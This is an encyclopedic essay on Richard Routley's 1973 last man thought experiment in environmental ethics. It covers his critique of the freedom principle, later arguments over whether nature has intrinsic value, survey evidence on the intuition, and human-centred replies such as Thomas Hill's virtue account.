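# Routley's Last Man Argument and the Value of Nature Apart from Humans

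## The last man example and the principle it was meant to refute

The last man argument is a thought experiment in environmental ethics, the branch of philosophy that studies how humans ought to treat nature and what value nature has. In it, the last human alive spends his remaining time painlessly killing every animal and plant he can reach. He harms no other human, since none are left, but many readers judge that he acts wrongly. If they are right, a morality that forbids only harm to people is incomplete, and philosophers have argued for half a century about what it lacks.

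The case comes from Richard Routley (1935–1996), a New Zealand-born logician who spent most of his career at the Australian National University in Canberra. He worked for two decades with the philosopher Val Routley, then his wife, who later took the name Val Plumwood. In 1983 he took the surname Sylvan, "of the forest", so the literature cites him under both names. Routley (1973), in *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?*, set out the example in six pages of conference proceedings. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, a close study of the example's logic, reports that Routley had read an early version to philosophers in Hamilton, New Zealand, and gave a shortened one in September 1973 at the World Congress of Philosophy in Varna, Bulgaria. Few libraries held the proceedings, and for six years hardly anyone outside Australia discussed the case in print. Most people now read the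 paper in anthologies. Attfield (2008), in *The Ethics of the Environment*, reprints it as the opening chapter and counts it among three essays of the early 1970s with which environmental ethics became a self-conscious branch of philosophy.

Routley's target is a form of anthropocentrism, the view that only humans and their interests matter morally in their own right. On this view, as McShane (2009) explains in *Environmental Ethics*, everything else matters only insofar as it affects humans. Philosophers usually frame the dispute in terms of instrumental and intrinsic value. A thing has instrumental value as a means to something else, as fruit does for the bats that feed on it, and intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) gives the example of a wild plant that might have both, being useful in medicine and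 also worth keeping whether or not anyone ever falls ill. Calling a value intrinsic doesn't settle where it comes from. Someone can hold that a forest is valuable for its own sake and still think it would have no value if nobody had ever cared about forests.

### Does concern for nature need a new ethic?

In 1949 the American forester Aldo Leopold had called for an ethic that would govern people's relation to land, animals and plants. He gave the example of a farmer who clears the trees from a steep slope, turns his cows into the clearing and lets rain, rocks and soil wash down into the community creek, yet is still respected by his neighbours. Leopold concluded that morality did not yet cover such conduct and should be extended to it.

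Routley accepted, for the sake of argument, that the farmer acted wrongly, but he denied that traditional ethics fail to cover such conduct. He thought they cover it and permit it. For example, the sentence "Crusoe ought not to be mutilating those trees" makes sense within traditional morality but is false there, so long as Crusoe's hacking interferes with nobody else. If Leopold is right to condemn what his neighbours accept, then people have to give up a judgement they now hold rather than fill a gap in their ethics.

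It is less clear whether that amounts to a new ethic, as Routley acknowledged. Physicists can disagree about whether a development is a new physics or a modification of the old, and moral systems are much vaguer than physical theories. Western morality is also varied, and may already contain neglected principles that meet an environmentalist's needs.

To test that possibility, Routley turned to the Australian philosopher John Passmore, who had distinguished three Western traditions about the human place in nature. In the dominant tradition, man is a despot. Nature exists for his sake and he may treat it as he likes, a view that contradicts any environmental ethic. In a lesser tradition, man is a steward, something like a farm manager, who must make the land productive without deliberately degrading it. In another, he is a perfecter who cooperates with nature by bringing out its potential,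 though the main test of perfection is usefulness to humans.

The stewardship and perfection traditions would condemn Leopold's farmer, but Routley objected that both recommend interference everywhere. He suspected that their ideal was for the whole land surface of the earth to look like the small farms and villages of northern Europe. With a growing population on a finite planet, either tradition leads to what he called a principle of total use, under which every natural area should serve human ends. An environmental ethic, as he understood it, would keep some worthwhile places free from substantial human interference. He conceded in a note that the principle would do little harm in practice if "use" were stretched to cover leaving a place alone. He also wondered for whom the steward is supposed to be looking after things once the religious background has gone.

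Passmore drew a more hopeful lesson from the same history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubted that anyone could abruptly overhaul a moral tradition and expected new attitudes to nature to win wide support only if they had some continuity with the old ones.

Routley took the last remaining candidate more seriously than the others. Modern moralists have qualified the despot's licence, so that people may do as they please with nature except where this interferes with other people. This principle rules out what the farmer does, because other people use the creek. It also rules out business pollution that will damage the health of future humans, and on a crowded planet it might even limit the size of families. People who think that ordinary morality, applied with enough foresight, can deal with environmental problems are probably relying on this principle.

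### The freedom principle

Routley, a logician by training, argued against this position by treating an ethical system roughly as a theory, a structured set of propositions that includes general principles about what is obligatory, permissible or wrong. Two systems are different if their principles differ. He called a family of systems with the same core principles, such as the many versions of Christian ethics, a super ethic. A critic can therefore show that Western ethics is inadequate by finding a core principle that its theories share and a case in which that principle gives the wrong answer, without examining each theory separately.

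Routley took the principle he meant to refute from a 1972 book on economic growth and environmental decay by P. W. Barkley and D. W. Seckler, who presented it as the liberal philosophy of the Western world. It holds that a person should be able to do what he wishes, provided that (1) he does not harm others and (2) he is not likely to harm himself irreparably. Routley remarked that people praise this as a freedom principle, but he called it "basic (human) chauvinism" because it puts humans first and "everything else a bad last".

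In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley later defined human chauvinism as substantially inferior treatment of whatever is not human, without sufficient justification. The term is therefore an accusation, and anyone who believes that humans have earned their privileged place will deny that it applies to them. Calling such people chauvinists does not refute them, so the argument has to rest on the counterexamples.

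What the freedom principle forbids depends on how one reads "harm" and "others". Harm is narrower than damage to someone's interests. If I detest you, it may be in my interest that you stop breathing, but your breathing does not harm me and you are free to continue. As for "others", Routley pointed out that the word has several possible readings and that the principle changes with each:

- If it means other humans, the principle gives no direct protection to anything else.
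- If it means other persons, it would also protect, say, intelligent extraterrestrials.
- If it means other sentient beings, cattle come under its protection and trees still do not. A sentientist, who holds that all and only beings able to feel matter morally in their own right, would read it this way.

It is also unclear whether the principle covers only people now alive or extends to future people, remote generations, or everyone who could possibly exist. Routley thought the widest reading would make the principle completely unworkable, presumably because almost any act is bad for somebody who might have existed. The principle is usually assumed to cover present and future others at most.

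Routley also objected to where the freedom principle places the burden of proof. Under the principle, every act is permissible until an objector shows that it harms somebody, so a person who wants to flatten a forest does not have to justify doing so.

### The argument in steps

The last man, in Routley's telling, has survived "the collapse of the world system". He then goes about eliminating every living thing he can, animal or plant, "but painlessly if you like, as at the best abattoirs". Routley called this a counterexample and did not lay it out as a formal argument, but Lamb is surely right that it belongs in one:

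1. If the freedom principle is true, what the last man does is permissible.
2. What the last man does is not permissible.
3. Therefore the freedom principle is false.

The argument has a valid form, *modus tollens*, so a critic has to reject a premise. Objecting that the case is far-fetched doesn't help, because a correct moral principle is supposed to hold universally, and Routley assessed principles across all "ideal situations", including imagined ones. One situation in which the freedom principle permits a wrong act is enough to refute it.

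The details of the story protect the first premise. Because the man is the last, no other human, living or future, can suffer from what he does. Because he kills painlessly, no one can object that the animals suffer. The Ethics Centre's *Thought Experiment* (2021) connects this detail to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who thought that animals deserve moral concern because they can suffer. Even he would have no pain to point to here. One might reply that a painless death still harms an animal that had a life ahead of it. If so, a freedom principle that protects all sentient beings forbids killing the animals, and the example has to depend on the destruction of plants.

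That is one reason why he destroys every living thing and not only the animals. The other is that total destruction leaves no creature for whom the rest could have been useful. If he had felled only the forests, a critic could say that he wronged the birds. Lamb has the destruction happen after the man's own death, though the man might arrange it in advance. Then nothing he destroys could have been of use even to him, and clause (2), about irreparable harm to oneself, does not apply.

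The second premise has much less support. Routley appeals to the reader's own judgement, saying that one need not hold "esoteric values" to think that Mr. Last Man behaves badly. He also suggests that people's values may have shifted in an environmental direction before their official principles did. Don Mannison, a philosopher at the University of Queensland, accepted the first premise but not the second. He asked what one could say to a person, or a large group of people, who did not share the intuition. A survey would show only how people tend to answer, and Mannison wanted to know why that answer is right. Routley's paper does not address this question, so its argument has force only for readers who already condemn the last man.

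Even if both premises are true, they establish the need for a new ethic only if the freedom principle is a core principle of the whole Western family. Some readers were persuaded that it is, including the American environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who wrote in 1979 that he had been unable to find a major European ethical system that passes Routley's test. Lamb is more cautious and mentions ideal utilitarianism, the theory that one should bring about as much good as possible, where the good includes things such as beauty as well as pleasure. Some philosophers have argued that ideal utilitarians were never committed to the freedom principle. Attfield also notes that people who accept Routley's verdict on nature may find the same verdict in old sources such as Psalm 104, so refuting the principle does not show that its replacement must be new.

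### The last people, the entrepreneur and the blue whale

The last man seems to destroy things for no good reason, so a defender of the freedom principle could easily add a clause (3), that a person must not wilfully destroy natural resources. Stewards and perfecters would welcome the clause because they also object to what the last man does. Routley designed his next example to show that adding it would not save the principle.

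In the last people example, many humans are left, and they know that radiation has made it impossible for them to have children. They humanely exterminate every wild animal, clear the seas of fish, farm all arable land intensively and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They may believe that this is the way to salvation, or they may be meeting reasonable needs, or keeping everyone employed so that nobody broods too much on the coming extinction. Routley held that they behave badly, even though none of this is wilful destruction in the sense of clause (3) and none of it harms later people, since no one will come after them.

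This case is harder to judge than the last man's, whose victims die for nothing, because the last people get food, work and some peace of mind from what they do. But the example does remove the suspicion that the original case works only because the last man is a vandal, an advantage that retellings have tended to lose. When Callicott introduced the example to American readers in 1979, in the first issue of *Environmental Ethics*, he had the last generation destroy all life "in bitterness", a motive absent from Routley's version. Lamb objects, correctly, that a spiteful motive defeats the example's purpose, because the last people would then be acting wrongly under clause (3).

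The great entrepreneur is another last man, who runs a huge complex of automated factories and farms and keeps extending it. Among other things, he makes cars from renewable and recyclable materials, sells them to a dummy buyer, and scraps and recycles them almost at once. His activity raises gross world product or fulfills a plan, and it increases his own welfare because he enjoys higher output. He does not waste resources in the ordinary sense. Routley observed that his conduct might satisfy Pareto optimality, the economists' standard for a situation in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Routley added that when the case is expanded from one industrialist to a whole industrial society, "the society looks rather like ours".

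Routley's vanishing species example was real rather than imaginary. Whalers were hunting the blue whale towards extinction for its oil and meat. The hunt did not harm the whalers or physically interfere with anyone else, although it upset some people, who might even have been willing to pay the whalers to stop. Nor did the whalers have to be acting out of wilfulness. The freedom principle therefore permits them to kill every last whale, and Routley expected the market to drive the species to extinction, or at least past the point of recovery. He made the same point about species that die out because people or their livestock have ruined the habitat, such as the Arabian oryx and several marsupials of the Australian plains.

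The blue whale example's realism makes it easier to dispute. Billions of people were alive in 1973 and more were to come, and one can argue that a world without blue whales is a loss to them. A loss is not necessarily a harm in Routley's narrow sense, but whether this one counts is open to dispute, and the last man example avoids that dispute. The blue whale example is therefore better for showing that the freedom principle has consequences outside philosophy than for refuting the principle.

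Routley anticipated the complaint that he was calling respected industrialists, fishermen and farmers immoral, and he accepted it. He answered that what such people do is evil to varying degrees, and in serious cases impermissible. He argued that if it is indefensible to kill or drive out indigenous peoples who stand in the way of an industrial development, it is also indefensible to slaughter the last blue whales for private profit.

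Routley was much less sure what should replace the principle. One tentative suggestion was to widen it so that it also forbids acts that would harm or interfere with other people if they were placed in the environment concerned, and to add a ban on wiping out species. (He describes the first change as an extension of clause (2), though harm to others falls under clause (1).) On this version, the last man does wrong because anyone who had been there would have suffered. This still makes the wrongness of destroying the living world depend on what people would lose, even if those people do not exist. Routley thought the repair "none too adequate", but his stated reason was that any freedom principle places the burden of proof on the objector. He thought it might be better to scrap the principle and list rights and permissible kinds of conduct directly, as a bill of rights does.

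### What the paper does not contain

The example is famous enough that people describe it without consulting the text, and some versions of it are not Routley's. The best known concerns a tree. Schmidtz (2015), in *Value in Nature*, imagines the last human reflecting that it would be fun to blow up the last remaining redwood. Villa (2025), in *Value Theory*, credits the redwood to Sylvan, and even Attfield, in the introduction to the volume that reprints the paper, has the last man chopping down a tree for no good reason. The 1973 paper contains no such scene. The difference affects the argument because a man who blows up a tree for fun has the sort of motive that the last people example removes, and because destroying a single tree leaves much of the living world standing.

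Routley did not claim that trees have rights, although the law professor Christopher Stone had proposed in 1972 that courts should give natural objects legal standing. Routley kept to the conventional view that whoever has rights also has interests and responsibilities, which trees do not. He argued that it may be wrong to mutilate a tree even if the tree has no right against mutilation, just as it may be wrong to damage a piece of property. People can have obligations that concern practically anything. The philosopher H. J. McCloskey, whom Lamb quotes on this point, had argued that even the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, though this would not be a duty *to* the painting.

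The most common error is the claim that Routley concluded in 1973 that nature has intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he explained that the last man's act is wrong because the things he destroys have such value, and it cites the 1973 paper and a longer one that both Routleys published in 1980. The later paper does say that the last man destroys things of value, but Lamb shows that the earlier one never mentions intrinsic value. In it, Routley said that the last man acts wrongly "on environmental grounds", without saying what those grounds were. G. E. Moore had used a comparable case to argue for intrinsic value in 1903, comparing a beautiful world and an ugly one that nobody would ever see, but Lamb finds no sign that Routley referred to it.

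## From a wrong act to value in nature

The 1973 paper never mentions intrinsic value. According to Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, Val Routley was the first to bring it into the debate about a new ethic, in a 1975 review that criticised Passmore for not seriously considering whether nature has such value. Four years later, Callicott held that an environmental ethic must give nonhuman things "more than mere instrumental value", since otherwise it would only be a complicated form of prudence.

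Richard and Val Routley took the step together in *Human Chauvinism and Environmental Ethics* (1980), a 94-page expansion of the original six-page paper. They argued that the freedom principle, which concerns what people may do, is paired with a value principle, which concerns what things are worth. According to the value principle, which Lamb quotes in full, a thing has value only if humans have some use or concern for it, or if human labour or ingenuity produced it, and nothing else needs to count in deciding what is best. The two principles fit together because, if a wild forest is worth only what it is worth to people, it is hard to see what could be wrong with burning it, apart from harm to people.

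The Routleys then reprinted the last man and last people examples, almost word for word, as counterexamples to both principles. Their most important addition is the remark that the last people have "destroyed much of value". But the word "concern" makes the value principle harder to refute than it looks. A forest that somebody loves is of concern to a human, so it meets the principle's condition for value. The example therefore works only if the last man does not care about the forest and everyone who cared about it before him is left aside.

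### The added premise

The argument from the act to the value needs a premise that the 1973 paper does not contain:

1. What the last man does is wrong.
2. It is wrong because it destroys something valuable in itself.
3. Therefore something other than humans is valuable in itself.

The second line entails the conclusion without any help from the first. The first line does not entail it, because a person can consistently accept that the last man acts wrongly and deny that nature has value apart from humans. He might think, for example, that the last man acts wrongly because he destroys things for no reason, or that people have a duty to leave living things alone whatever those things are worth. To establish that nature has this value, one has to show that the loss of something valuable explains the wrongness better than such alternatives do.

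The loss of useful things cannot explain why the last man acts wrongly, because nobody is left to use them. A bad motive cannot explain the wrong in the last people example, because the last people have none. Lamb thinks this example adds something further, because the last people benefit from the destruction for a while. If they still act wrongly, a natural explanation is that the intrinsic value of the animals and forests outweighs those temporary benefits, but a strict duty would also explain why the benefits do not justify the destruction.

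In 1973 Routley considered another alternative, which was to forbid acts that would harm people if people were there. By 1980 he and Val Routley regarded appeals to such hypothetical visitors as "a disguised intrinsic value position". Lamb replies that these appeals are human chauvinism extended to possible worlds, and he seems to be right. If the last man had to spare only what imaginary visitors would enjoy or need, he might have much less to save, because few visitors would miss a parasitic worm, though they would presumably miss the forests.

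Hyde argues that everybody already accepts that something has intrinsic value, so the added premise does not introduce a new kind of value. If a thing is valuable only as a means, then whatever it is a means to must also be valuable, and the series has to stop at something valuable for its own sake. Routley and Routley take this argument from Aristotle and use it against people who say that all value consists in serving human interests. Such people have to treat serving human interests as worthwhile in itself. The dispute is therefore about which things have intrinsic value. Lamb points out, however, that the argument shows only that something has it, and gives no reason to think that forests do.

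Whether nature has value apart from humans can make a practical difference. The Routleys borrowed an example from Christopher Stone, who compared two ways of assessing the damage to a polluted river. If only the losses to the river's human users count, a polluter can compensate them and keep polluting, which may cost much less than cleaning the water. If the river's own condition counts, adequate compensation means restoring it.

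### Moore's two worlds

Moore's comparison of two unseen worlds comes from his *Principia Ethica* (1903). The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had written that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore replied that he did. He asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, and nobody will ever enjoy the one or hate the other. Moore still thought it better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one.

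He called his procedure the method of isolation. To find out whether something has intrinsic value, one imagines that it exists alone and asks whether its existence would still be good. To compare two things, one imagines each existing alone and asks which would be better. A thing in isolation cannot be a means to anything else, so any value it still has must be intrinsic.

Lamb reads the last man example as an application of the same method, in which the reader compares a living earth with a dead one, both empty of people forever. Routley achieves the isolation by making his character the last human, while Moore stipulates it. But Moore's readers rank two worlds, whereas Routley's judge an act. Someone could agree that the living earth is better and still deny that the last man has any duty to preserve it, or condemn the last man without having an opinion about which earth is better.

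The Routleys called Moore's account of value chauvinistic and cited against it "beautiful worlds lacking conscious beings", although Moore had described such a world himself. They were thinking of a later passage in *Principia Ethica*, where he says that beauty by itself has negligible value compared with being conscious of it.

Moore then gave up even the negligible value. In his *Ethics* of 1912 he wrote that nothing seemed to be an intrinsic good unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. By 1942 he held that no state of affairs can be good unless it involves somebody's having some experience. On that view a planet of plants has no intrinsic value for a fire to destroy. Moore had invented the method, and his own verdict on the same kind of case changed, so it is risky to rely heavily on one reader's reaction to an isolated world, though the change does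 not prove that he was wrong in 1903.

Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, has a different objection to looking for nature's value in isolation. In the 1970s the Cape Barren goose was in danger of extinction, and every breeding pair was precious. Some twenty years later the geese were so numerous that they were sometimes a nuisance, and one pair mattered much less, although the birds themselves had not changed. Much of what conservationists care about, such as rarity or a species' role in its habitat, depends on a thing's surroundings, so it is lost when the thing is considered in isolation. Green uses the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's distinction between valuing something as an end and thinking that its value depends only on its own nature. The geese might have been worth saving for their own sake, but only because so few were left. In that case they had intrinsic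 value in the sense usual in this debate, but Moore's test would not detect it. Green allows that the biosphere as a whole may be an exception. The last man destroys something close to the whole biosphere, so her objection weakens Routley's example less than it weakens arguments about particular species.

### Works of art, a sacred place and a world of plants

Philosophers have varied the example to find out exactly what readers value in it. Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's in Canberra, applied it to works of art in a 1974 address. He imagined that the human species, and any other persons there may be, were certain to perish next Christmas Day. He thought anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same time. If so, people do not value art only for the pleasure it gives them. Benn conceded this even though he was otherwise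 defending human chauvinism, but Lamb doubts that many people share the intuition. Even if they do, the example does not refute the value principle, which allows value to whatever human labour or ingenuity has produced.

The Routleys described a place that an Aboriginal tribe holds sacred and has decorated with cave paintings. A Westerner who thinks in terms of human benefit would protect it for the sake of the tribe and the paintings. If the tribe died out and the paintings were lost, he would see no objection to mining the uranium underneath. In the tribe's view, the obligation to the place would outlast the people who recognised it. Lamb notes that this example works much like the last people example, except that it appeals to the reader's sympathy rather than disgust. It also improves on Benn's case because nobody made the place itself.

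Neither case settles whether plants matter apart from animals. Since a sentientist can object to the animals' deaths alone, the Routleys imagined a wilderness without animals, where the last people are the only animals left in the world. They claimed that destroying the plants would still be wrong. They also described a world that has only ever contained plants, "of botanically rich form", and called it a fine world. Similarly, Green finds it plausible that a planet with unconscious life is worth more than a barren rock, even in a universe where no being capable of valuing anything has evolved.

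The Routleys admitted that a sentientist can reject these cases, and said that a utilitarian who counts only sentient creatures must. They contrasted value with electric charge. An environmentalist and a defender of animals would agree about whether a plant carries a charge, but they may well disagree about whether it has value once no animals remain. The Routleys concluded that judgements of value depend on a theory of what is valuable, and they warned against overrating particular examples. The original example therefore persuades more people but leaves it unclear what they value. The plant-only version makes that clear but persuades few who did not already think that plants matter.

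The Routleys proposed that a natural system's diversity, naturalness, integrity, stability and harmony each add to its value, other things being equal. These factors can conflict. Replacing some of the trees in a simple temperate rainforest with exotic species makes it more diverse but less natural, and does not improve it. Planting suitable exotics may improve an eroded stream bank, because the bank has already lost its naturalness. Human welfare also counts, but other factors can outweigh it.

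In 1983 the philosopher Janna Thompson objected that such a theory permits too much. If aliens testing neutron bombs had caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, it would be hard to argue that the environments were less valuable several million years later, once new plants and animals had established themselves. By similar reasoning, she suggested, the last people might do no wrong in destroying large parts of the planet, as long as they left something that could recover. Lamb answers that she neglects naturalness, which deliberate destruction violates, and that a much later recovery does not excuse the original act. Her objection does not apply to the last man if he succeeds in killing everything.

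### Value with no one left to value it

Once the last man is dead, nobody remains to judge anything good or bad, so one may wonder how it could matter whether the forests are still standing. A similar question arises about a forest-covered planet in a universe where no valuer ever evolves. Such a universe is a possible world, which is the philosophers' term for a complete way things might have been. Philosophers have given three accounts of whether the forest in that world could have value.

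Mannison held that "a world sans valuers is eo ipso a world sans values", so the forest planet is worth no more than Moore's heap of filth. Lamb points out that if value also requires a valuer at the same time, the earth the last man leaves behind would be no worse dead than alive, and a kinder last man who spared everything would have achieved nothing better. Anyone who condemns the last man for destroying value cannot accept this, but Mannison could, because he was not convinced that the last man acts wrongly.

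In *Why Preserve Species?* (1980), Robert Elliot asks whether saving a species has any value beyond its consequences for the individual members. He thought that a thing's value depends on someone valuing it at some time. The valuer and the thing need not exist at the same time, so a forest can still be valuable long after everyone who cared about it has died. He later applied the same idea to worlds that have no valuers at all. On his account, someone who thinks the forest planet would be valuable is valuing it from the actual world. This is still a subjectivist view of value, but it allows a reader to condemn the last man.

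Green objects that subjectivism makes value depend on popular opinion. If most people see a leech-filled ditch where a few see a wild river of great value, she argues, the subjectivist has to side with the majority. Including the dead and the unborn may make the problem worse, because most of them may not care for wilderness either. Lamb's analysis suggests that Elliot need not side with the majority. If being valued by someone is enough, one admirer makes the river valuable however many people despise it. But then one person who despises it intrinsically makes it vile, so the river is both valuable and vile. The subjectivist can avoid this by saying that the river is valuable for one person and vile for another, though then the two no longer seem to be disagreeing about the river.

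The Routleys agreed that there is no value without a valuer, but they required less than Elliot did, because they thought the valuer need only be possible. The forest planet can therefore have value even if no actual person ever thinks of it. They had already argued in 1979 that a thing can be valuable for its own sake without its value being "detached" from all valuing. The valuers in their analysis are ideal and need not exist, so a thing's value may be independent of what actual people prefer.

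They called this position "nonjective", meaning neither objective nor subjective. They rejected subjectivism because it reduces value to the states of actual valuers. They also rejected objectivism, the view that things have value in the way they have mass, because it seemed to require a special faculty for detecting values, and nobody had satisfactorily explained such a faculty.

Lamb argues that the examples do not force a choice between Elliot and the Routleys. Actual people do the judging in all of them, whether Routley, Moore or the reader, so the examples show at most that someone in the actual world can find value in a world without valuers. Elliot agrees with that. The examples do not test the further claim that a merely possible valuer would be enough. Lamb finds no evidence that the Routleys thought otherwise, and they said that a theory about the nature of value need not be tailored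 to a particular ethic.

One objection to the Routleys' view is that, if a possible valuer is enough for something to have value, a spokesman for the local development association could make any wasteland valuable by approving of it. The Routleys answered that not just any valuer counts. If a state of affairs has value, some possible valuer assigns it that value, but it does not follow that whatever a possible valuer approves of has value. This answers the objection, but it leaves the valuer little role in explaining why something has value. If the value determines which valuer counts, the view is closer to objectivism than the Routleys wanted.

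The Routleys avoided returning fully to objectivism by treating the truth of value judgements as relative to a system or culture. In 1986 Routley, by then named Sylvan, denied that there is one correct system of values, though he held that people can criticise other systems from within their own. On this view, a developer with a complete rival system could criticise his in the same way.

### Too close to humans or too far away

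In *The Modal Last Man* (2011), a blog post written after hearing Lamb speak about Routley, the logician Zach Weber argued that the example was meant to isolate the trees from all people, even possible ones. He therefore imagined the last *possible* person, who spends his remaining time killing all the trees. Every other possible world is empty of people. Weber held that if the original last man acts wrongly, so does this one, even though no possible valuer is left to give the trees their value.

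Lamb replied in the comments. He understood the Routleys to require only that someone could recognise a thing's value and support that judgement with a theory. Weber was asking for value that nobody could possibly recognise, which objectivists believe in but the Routleys did not. Lamb agreed that the last possible person would act wrongly, but said he could make that judgement only because he was an actual man considering the case. Weber accepted that he was insisting on "a blunt objectivism".

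Weber (2017), in *Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man*, turned the difficulty into a dilemma. If the last man is too close to human concerns, what he does cannot show that nature has intrinsic value, since the value may still come from people. Weber calls this the local problem. If the last man is too far from human concerns, words such as "valuable" lose their meaning, because they get it from beings who value things. This is the global problem. A successful example would have to avoid both problems, which seems impossible.

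Weber responds to the impossibility by proposing an "Ultramodal Last Man", a case that uses Routley's own work in metaphysics and non-classical logic. The blog post had already suggested a man who is the only person in any world, possible or impossible. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so nothing useful can follow from describing an impossible situation. Some non-classical logics block that inference, so philosophers can use them to reason about impossible situations without everything becoming true in them. Weber argues that one example can satisfy both conditions if impossible worlds are included. This solution is available only to philosophers who accept impossible worlds as evidence about value in this one.

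## Replies that keep humans at the centre

The last man argument infers that nature has value from the wrongness of destroying it, which works only if nothing else explains why the act is wrong. *The last man argument revisited* (Peterson and Sandin 2013) includes this requirement in its "wrongness-value principle". According to *Vain yksi heistä selviytyi* (Kaarlaakso 2025), a Finnish thesis on the last man, the principle holds that if it is wrong to destroy a thing deliberately, and there is no other reason why this is wrong, then the thing has positive non-instrumental value. Peterson and Sandin accept the principle but suspect that there is another reason. Most defenders of a human-centred ethic agree and try to supply one. Mannison instead doubted that the act is wrong.

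### Is the act wrong at all?

In a passage that Lamb quotes, Mannison considered calling people who lack the intuition morally immature, as the intuitionist A. C. Ewing might have done. But he could not see what moral maturity would mean here except coming to see what the rest of us see.

Altshuler, in *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, reports that many of his students do not think most of the last man cases involve wrongdoing. He also doubts that readers can ignore future generations when told to. And a feeling that something is wrong can persist even when a person rejects it. Altshuler says he might feel that it is wrong to take apart an old car, and still feel this after deciding that the feeling is ridiculous.

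At least two research teams have put versions of the case to the public. Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco (2022), in *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings explains the sense of moral duty*, surveyed 1,508 people in Singapore, selected to match the population in age, gender, race, income and region. The participants read that a world war had killed all but one human, who set a device to destroy all living things 1,000 months later and died soon after setting it. They rated how strongly they agreed that this was morally wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.4, well above the midpoint of 4.

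That is good evidence that the verdict is common, at least in Singapore, but the test was less strict than Routley's example. The story did not say that the animals would die painlessly, so some participants may have objected to their suffering. Participants had also just rated statements about whether people should protect nature even when it does not benefit humans, which may have made them more likely to condemn the act.

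Bastian, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects*, asked 102 online participants to imagine a last man who decides to destroy many things before he leaves for another planet. Participants rated how wrong it would be to destroy each of 22 things, again from 1 to 7. Eleven were things people tend to value for their own sake, such as an old-growth forest, a sea turtle and an original Picasso. The rest were more ordinary or useful counterparts, such as a pine plantation, turtle meat and a print of the Picasso. The average rating was 4.64 for the first eleven things and 3.06 for the rest.

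An earlier sample of 98 people had rated the same things without any story about a last man, and the averages were 5.79 and 3.64. The participants were different, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that people usually object to destroying such things partly because of those who would lose them, and that some of the objection remains when those people are gone. It is unclear how much of the remaining objection concerns nature, because the first list also included an antique table and a family ring. Even the second list, which included a roll of new bank notes that the last man could not spend, scored well above 1, so some participants may simply have disliked pointless destruction.

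The surveys make it hard to dismiss the verdict as peculiar to environmental philosophers, but they do not show which response is right. Yet Mannison's demand for a justification also threatens the freedom principle, since people usually support that principle by citing cases where it gives the right answer. Someone who distrusts all judgements about cases can reject the counterexample, but also loses much of the support for the principle.

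Peterson and Sandin have a more specific reason to distrust the intuition. According to Kaarlaakso, they think it weakens if nature is going to perish soon anyway, or if the man destroys the living things of a distant planet similar to earth. They argue that neither time nor distance should matter morally. Time doesn't seem a fair test, because a forest with one week left has less to lose than one with a million years left, even if both are valuable for their own sake. Distance is a better test. Kaarlaakso replies that some of their variants also require the man to act to save nature, whereas Routley's last man need only leave it alone. Kaarlaakso adds that nobody has established how widely people share these reactions.

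### What the act reveals about the man

Peterson and Sandin suggest that the last man's character may explain why his act seems wrong. Routley said nothing about his character, so readers may be reacting to the sort of person who would spend his final days killing things. They add that his act seems more wrong the worse his motives are. If readers were responding only to the value of what he destroys, his motives should make no difference.

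Thomas Hill, an American moral philosopher in the Kantian tradition, had worked out a view of this kind thirty years earlier. *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (Hill 1983) starts with a wealthy eccentric who buys a house with a beautiful garden, finds it needs tending and blocks the sun, and covers the whole yard with asphalt. Many people feel uneasy about this even if nobody else is worse off. Hill did not think plants' interests could explain the unease, since plants neither suffer nor want anything. He also set aside religious explanations, which persuade only some people, and Moore's intrinsic value, because nature lovers and strip miners will have different intuitions about it.

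Hill asked what sort of person would do the act, rather than why the act is wrong. He describes a grandson who feigns devotion to his grandmother to get an inheritance and secretly spits on her grave when she dies. The grandson may violate nobody's rights, but we still think badly of him.

Hill regards indifference to forests as a likely sign that a person lacks traits from which virtues develop, though he does not call the indifference itself a vice. Someone who measures everything by its effect on himself and his circle will find it hard to become humble. Someone with no feeling for natural beauty may also lack the curiosity and openness needed to appreciate other people.

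Hill's closest case to the last man is a critic who hikes in the Sierras and photographs wildflowers, but who thinks that once no sentient creatures are left, "we might as well blow up all plant life as well". Hill answers that people who take joy in something usually come to cherish it and want it to survive whether or not it is useful, as they do with mementos. The critic lacks this tendency, and Hill suspects that such a person would not be much inclined to feel grateful to people who are good to him.

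Hill assesses the person and not the act, so a defender of the freedom principle can accept everything Hill says. The last man would then be doing something permissible that reflects badly on him. But readers who agree with Routley think he ought not to do it.

The last people are a harder case for Hill than the last man. They may love the forests and fell them with regret because they need food and work, so they need not lack humility or gratitude. If they still act wrongly, as Routley held, a flaw of character does not explain why. Hill could reply that the judgement against them is weaker than the one against the last man, and Peterson and Sandin's observation about motives would support him.

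It is also doubtful that a destructive character is bad regardless of what the person destroys. We don't think worse of a man who enjoys knocking down his own sandcastles. If forests matter no more than sandcastles, it is unclear why being ready to destroy a forest is a defect. Hill considers a version of this objection: if humility means giving things the importance they deserve, one must first show that forests deserve any. He answers that humility requires being able to care about something beyond oneself and one's circle, and that a person who sees all nonsentient nature as a resource has probably not developed this ability. His answer avoids assuming that forests matter, but only by relying on a psychological generalisation. A person might develop the same ability by caring for strangers or animals, and Hill admits that there may be exceptions.

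In a 2006 paper, Hill tightened the connection by treating the proper valuing of nature as an essential part of a virtue he called "appreciation of the good". He thought this could explain, without any metaphysics of intrinsic value, why it is good to value natural things for their own sakes. But it is hard to see how valuing a forest could be appreciation of the good unless the forest is good. If the forest is good, Hill has accepted that it has intrinsic value in the sense that leaves open where the value comes from, and has rejected only theories such as Moore's about its source.

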